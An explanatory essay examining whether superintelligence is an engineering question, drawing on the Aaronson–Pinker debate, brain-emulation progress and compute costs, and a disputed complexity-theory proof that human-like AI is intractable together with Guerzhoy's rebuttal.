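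## Whether a possible superintelligence is an engineering question

Nobody can run Aaronson's experiment yet, either with a scanned brain or with a model that has read only old books, but his argument depends only on a fast Einstein being possible. In June, he concluded from that possibility that whether people can achieve superintelligence is "merely" an engineering question. In July, he explained that he saw no reason in physics or logic why superintelligence couldn't exist, and that whether it ever would was a question of technology and biology.

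This is a modest conclusion, and he admitted that he didn't know the answer to the engineering question. The example doesn't show that the question is nearly solved, though calling it "merely" an engineering question can suggest that.

### Four claims

Someone who calls a machine an engineering problem might mean any of these:

1. The laws of physics allow it.
2. People could build it with resources they can get.
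3. Somebody can specify it well enough for engineers to aim at it.
4. It would be worth building.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, met the first three conditions. Its designers knew they wanted to carry about a hundred passengers across the Atlantic in under four hours, and the British and French governments paid for it. But airlines stopped flying it in 2003, and passengers now cross more slowly than they could in 1976.

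A machine can also fail the second condition. In an earlier dispute with Pinker about how the mind works, the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes this line at the start of an argument that human-like AI is possible in principle but that nobody can build it in practice.

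The simulated Einstein is good evidence for the first claim. It also offers a way around the third, since copying a mind doesn't require a description of what makes it intelligent. The example doesn't support the second or fourth claim.

### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

Roger Penrose is the best-known opponent of the first claim. He argues from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of mechanical rules could prove, and concludes that brains must rely on physics no computer can reproduce. Critics usually reply that the theorem applies only to consistent sets of rules, and that nobody knows whether mathematicians' reasoning is consistent, since they make mistakes.

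Penrose's argument would also need new physics, for which there is no compelling evidence. A dualist could also deny the first claim by holding that something non-physical moves the neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for that one.

John Searle raised a different objection, that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a book of rules for answering Chinese questions. The man doesn't understand the questions or his answers, but he follows the rules so well that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker.

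Even if Searle is right, mathematicians could still check and use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out of the room on slips of paper, so his objection doesn't affect Aaronson's claim about what a machine would output. The objection would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know whether the simulated Einstein had feelings.

### From the 2008 roadmap to the fruit fly

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which was then largely theoretical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the progress since. An emulation requires researchers to record what the neurons do, map how they connect, and build a working model from both. This is roughly how far they had got with five animals:

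| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, about ten times over | About half at once |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands at once |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million, or 1% |
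| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from patients |

Brain emulation has had its greatest success with the fruit fly. Models of the fly's whole brain, based on its wiring diagram, have correctly predicted which circuits it uses for feeding and grooming. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of its behaviour. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how hormones and other chemicals change that response. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these details an emulation can leave out.

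The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. The first worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of the whole brain would need at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of storage, though the best compression might make them a hundred times smaller. If the price fell by another factor of 1,000, the scan would cost $8.6 billion, a sum governments do spend on scientific projects.

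Recording neural activity is a harder problem. Anatomists can study a dead brain for as long as they like, but neurons can be recorded only in a living one, and physical limits may prevent researchers from ever recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the method to larger brains. Even if the pathologist had preserved Einstein's brain in cold formaldehyde, researchers would need this method to infer what its neurons did.

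They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without copying the processes that produce them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. Anyone who tried to recreate Einstein from his papers and letters would have the same problem, especially with physics he hadn't yet thought of.

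### The price of a further factor of 1,000

Aaronson says that if an AI Einstein is possible, "then it can be sped up a thousandfold". In principle it can, but somebody has to supply the computer. Here are some estimates of the operations per second that a human brain would require:

| Estimate | At normal speed | At 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaling up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |
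| Zanichelli and colleagues' mouse neurons, times 86 billion | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2008 roadmap, simple spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 2008 roadmap, detailed electrical model of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The second row is a rough calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million operations a second for a mouse neuron, and a human neuron may need more.

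The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, so the uncertainty about how much detail to simulate matters far more than the speed-up does. The fastest supercomputers now perform somewhat more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If Moravec was right, one of them has enough arithmetic to run Einstein at a thousand times normal speed, and only the brain scan is missing. If the detailed electrical model is necessary, the same job would take about ten million of them. (The roadmap's most extreme case, which follows individual molecules, needs 10<sup>43</sup> operations a second without any speed-up.)

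The speed record for supercomputers took 11 years to rise from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and another 14 to reach 10<sup>18</sup>. A further factor of 1,000 therefore requires either a thousand times as much hardware or something like 14 years of waiting, if progress doesn't slow down again. It needn't use more electricity per thought, because a computer 1,000 times faster would do the same number of operations for a year of Einstein's thinking and finish them in 8.8 hours.

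Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than arithmetic does. By their figures, simulating a mouse brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while one of the best current chips has 0.288 terabytes. At the same amount of memory per neuron, simulating a human brain would take 4,500 to 9,000 such chips for memory alone.

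Those chips would have to exchange signals very quickly. A signal takes roughly a millisecond or more to pass from one neuron to the next, so at 1,000 times normal speed the computer would have about a microsecond to deliver it. Light can cross a large building in that time, travelling 300 metres, but ordinary networks between servers already take about a microsecond to deliver a signal. At a million times normal speed, which Bostrom also imagined, light could travel only 30 centimetres in the time available, so the computer would have to fit in a box about that size.

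Detailed simulations are still slower than the brains they imitate. In late 2025, the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, and researchers in Japan ran a model of nearly the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. The same model would have to run 32,000 times faster to match Aaronson's factor.

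None of this rules out a fast Einstein, but building one would require solving several open problems in biology. Aaronson similarly cited the difficulty of scanning brains, "especially deceased ones", as one reason not to expect AI to come from emulation.

### A proof that people can't build human-like AI

Today's AI companies train their systems on what people have written and done. van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can produce a human-like mind in this way. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation and what some person did in it. She has to find a program that behaves like a person in new situations. They make the task easy for her in several respects:

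- Her examples contain no errors or bias.
- She may use any method, including ones that nobody has invented.
- Thinking is computation, so a suitable program certainly exists.
- Her program has to do only slightly better than chance, and she doesn't have to succeed every time.

In symbols, her program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show 5 of them, a random guess succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia must succeed slightly more often. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of *n*.

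According to the theorem, her problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. If the time instead doubles with each extra bit, a 300-bit situation takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof borrows a result about a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw items from some source, each a string of bits with the label 0 or 1. Somebody promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable (assuming, as nearly everyone in his field does, that certain famous hard problems have no fast solution). The argument then runs:

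1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for her problem.
2. Give it items from the puzzle, and call each string a "situation" and each label a "behaviour".
3. Test the program it produces on new items. If the program does clearly better than a coin, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, after enough attempts, they almost certainly aren't.
4. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she has no such method.

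Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously.

### What is wrong with the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. The strings and labels in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and they need not resemble human behaviour. Ingenia's method could therefore work very well on people even if it fails on the puzzle. If "human-like AI" means a method that can learn from every such source, the theorem may be true, but it then shows only that some simple rules are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

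Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally imply that no program can learn to label these photographs, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. In case someone objects that the network managed an intractable task, he adds the simple task of saying whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which the proof would also imply is intractable.

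Real human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. A learning method with a suitable bias can exploit this structure, just as the network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to pictures. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's advantages make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But they also made her task harder by letting the examples come from anywhere, so the result isn't a lower bound.

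One could try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no one can learn to predict the result from examples. Guerzhoy replies that this failure would be obvious but uninteresting, because it comes from keeping the key out of the training examples. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. The dispute therefore leaves that question open, which weakens any argument against AI that cites the theorem.

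### Whether the theorem applies to a copied brain

Even a correct version of the theorem wouldn't rule out Aaronson's Einstein, because Ingenia can observe only what people do, whereas someone emulating a brain has the brain itself. Similarly, working out a cipher machine's wiring from its coded messages may be hopeless, but if you have the machine, you can take it apart and copy each wheel.

The distinction is slightly less sharp for real brains, because a scan leaves many properties of the neurons unknown. Researchers have to fit these to recordings, which is again learning from examples. Zanichelli and colleagues say passive recordings often can't determine the values, so they want experimenters to switch particular neurons on and off and see what changes. Being able to intervene gives the learner an advantage Ingenia doesn't have. For some simple machines, computer scientists have shown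 that a learner who may ask questions can succeed quickly where one who only watches probably can't.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that remaking human minds is intractable in general, and that nobody can automate "the creation of minds". Their theorem doesn't support a claim that broad. The theorem also concerns human-likeness, which a superintelligence might not need, since a machine could surpass every physicist at physics without behaving like one.

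### Copying without a definition

Pinker wrote in the June post that we can say what counts as intelligent "only with a criterion for intelligence." If he is right, engineers who set out to build a superintelligence don't know what they are trying to build. Better formal definitions might help them, but so far each one depends on somebody's choice of weights.

Copying avoids this problem. A photocopier can reproduce a page of Chinese without understanding it, and a good enough scanner could likewise reproduce Einstein's talent for physics without anybody knowing what that talent consists of. This is the best part of Aaronson's case against the demand for a definition.

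But people who copy a brain still need to know whether the copy is good. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that their field has no standard tests, and they propose rating models on, for example, the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, and how the network changes as it learns. Researchers can compare the behaviour of a copied mouse brain with that of the animal, but for Einstein they have only the historical record. A copy could repeat everything in that record and still lack whatever would have led him to the next theory.

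Copying alone also isn't enough to produce an improvement. Aaronson suggested keeping the best of a hundred differently educated Einsteins, which requires deciding which is best. For physics, it would be enough to judge them by whether they find theories that predict new observations, without defining intelligence. Engineers usually work with targets like this. For example, a company can train a program to produce proofs that a computer will accept, or to drive with fewer crashes.

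So Pinker's demand is too strong if he means that nobody can build a capable machine without a criterion for intelligence. It is more reasonable as advice about goals with many parts. Engineers can work toward a thousand separate targets, but they won't know whether the list leaves out something that matters.

### What a copy implies about other designs

Aaronson doesn't expect anybody to build AI by "slavishly emulating humans", and Pinker used this against him in his June reply. Pinker pointed out that no one was reverse-engineering the connections in Einstein's brain, and that AI didn't think as Einstein did, by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations. He said people would more likely train a network on billions of physics problems and hope that it learned the patterns. If they do it that way, it is unclear why the possibility of an emulation should matter.

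Knowing that a superintelligence is possible helps engineers a little. If a brain emulation could produce certain answers, then at least one program produces them, and other programs could produce the same answers by different methods. The emulation also sets an upper limit on how much computing is necessary, since a design that needed more would be pointless. Similarly, would-be aviators could see from birds that things heavier than air can fly, but they couldn't learn from birds how to build a propeller or an engine.

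The example doesn't show how hard it is to find one of these other programs. In 2010, Chalmers thought this was the biggest obstacle to AI. He thought faster hardware wouldn't be enough because people also had to find the right algorithms, and nobody had come close.

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. This argument supports methods such as machine learning better than the emulation argument does, because evolution also worked by trial and error rather than by copying a finished mind. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of animals, and Chalmers admits that it may have needed enormous luck. We wouldn't exist if it had failed, so we can't tell from its success how often such a process would fail.

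Chalmers also thinks learning and artificial evolution would be easier to improve on than emulation, because engineers can adjust the method and run it for longer. Aaronson's example therefore supports emulation, the method least likely to go beyond human ability. The methods people actually use may go further, but they need separate evidence, and since 2022 most of that evidence has come from what trained models can do.

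### The vacuum cleaner and the computer

In July, Pinker argued that something can be possible and still never arrive. His example was nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people once expected but "almost certainly never will" get, because they would be formidably difficult to make and of dubious benefit. Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, predicted in 1955 that they would probably be a reality within ten years. Pinker thought surpassing humans at "everything" would be similar, since even driving had proved so hard, and he asked what incentive anybody had to duplicate an entire human being.

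Aaronson thought that much of this depended on timescale. His imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic of the computer might add that each of its many jobs was difficult enough by itself. Aaronson said this would be entirely right as practical advice to computer designers with a century of work ahead of them, but entirely wrong as an argument that the device was incoherent.

The history of computing fits both views. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s. It was physically possible, and he had specified it in some detail, but he never managed to build it. People built general-purpose computers about a century later, using electronics instead of brass wheels. A sceptic who advised Babbage's backers not to fund him would have been right that he wouldn't finish his machine, but wrong to think that general-purpose computers couldn't be built.

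Which comparison fits better depends on what the finished machine would be good for. A vacuum cleaner with a reactor would clean the carpet no better than one that plugs into the wall. A general-purpose computer was worth developing because one design could replace thousands of special machines, so its makers could spread the development cost across everyone who wanted any of those machines. A superintelligence would be more like the computer in this respect. If it could do most intellectual work, its builders would find it worth having even if they didn't care about a particular task, such as babysitting.

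Pinker's question about duplicating a human is a good one, but it is about emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that. Far more people are trying to outdo humans at particular kinds of work, and the success of all-purpose language models suggests that Pinker underestimated the demand for a general tool.

In a sense, nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners do exist. Most of France's electricity comes from nuclear power, so millions of people there run their vacuum cleaners on electricity from reactors. AI could develop similarly, with ordinary gadgets drawing on a few very capable general systems in data centres. Gadgets would then keep getting better, as Pinker expects, but they would rely on the kind of general system Aaronson has in mind.

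Whether an AI is "worth building" also depends on who decides. A vacuum cleaner has to appeal to millions of households, but one determined organisation could build a dangerous AI that nobody else wanted. In the June comments, Aaronson asked how confident anyone could be that no organisation would ever be willing to release an AI with an open-ended goal. Mateus Araújo answered that a company might tell its AI to raise the share price.

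### Copies and scale

On his blog 4 gravitons, von Hippel gives a general reason to expect that if a machine is possible, it will lead to a superhuman one. Technology is replicable and scalable. People who know how to build something can build more of it, and with more resources they can try to build a bigger one. Evolution can do both only unreliably, so the fact that it never produced a mind a thousand times better than ours doesn't show that engineers can't.

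The replication half of the argument is stronger. A university spends years training each new physicist and still can't make another Einstein. The first emulation of a physicist might cost trillions of dollars to scan, but a second copy would need only the hardware to run it. Similarly, a developer trains a language model once and then runs it for millions of people.

Scaling has a worse record. Engineers know how to make faster airliners, yet airliners haven't become faster since the 1960s, apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival. Boaz Barak pointed out in Aaronson's comments that the cost of training an AI model grew roughly with the square of its size, so a model 100 times larger would cost 10,000 times as much. Making a model ten times larger usually made it only somewhat better. Companies have found some cheaper methods and may find more, but they can't count on size alone.

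Von Hippel allows for this. He thinks even a bad algorithm could get there eventually, and that the remaining, unsettled question is how fast. For the exponential problems Pinker raised, it could take a very long time.

Aaronson's argument doesn't depend on the ability being general. If people can build a machine that does one job, whether folding proteins or writing contracts, they can usually build more and often improve them. The argument therefore applies equally to Pinker's separate gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein.
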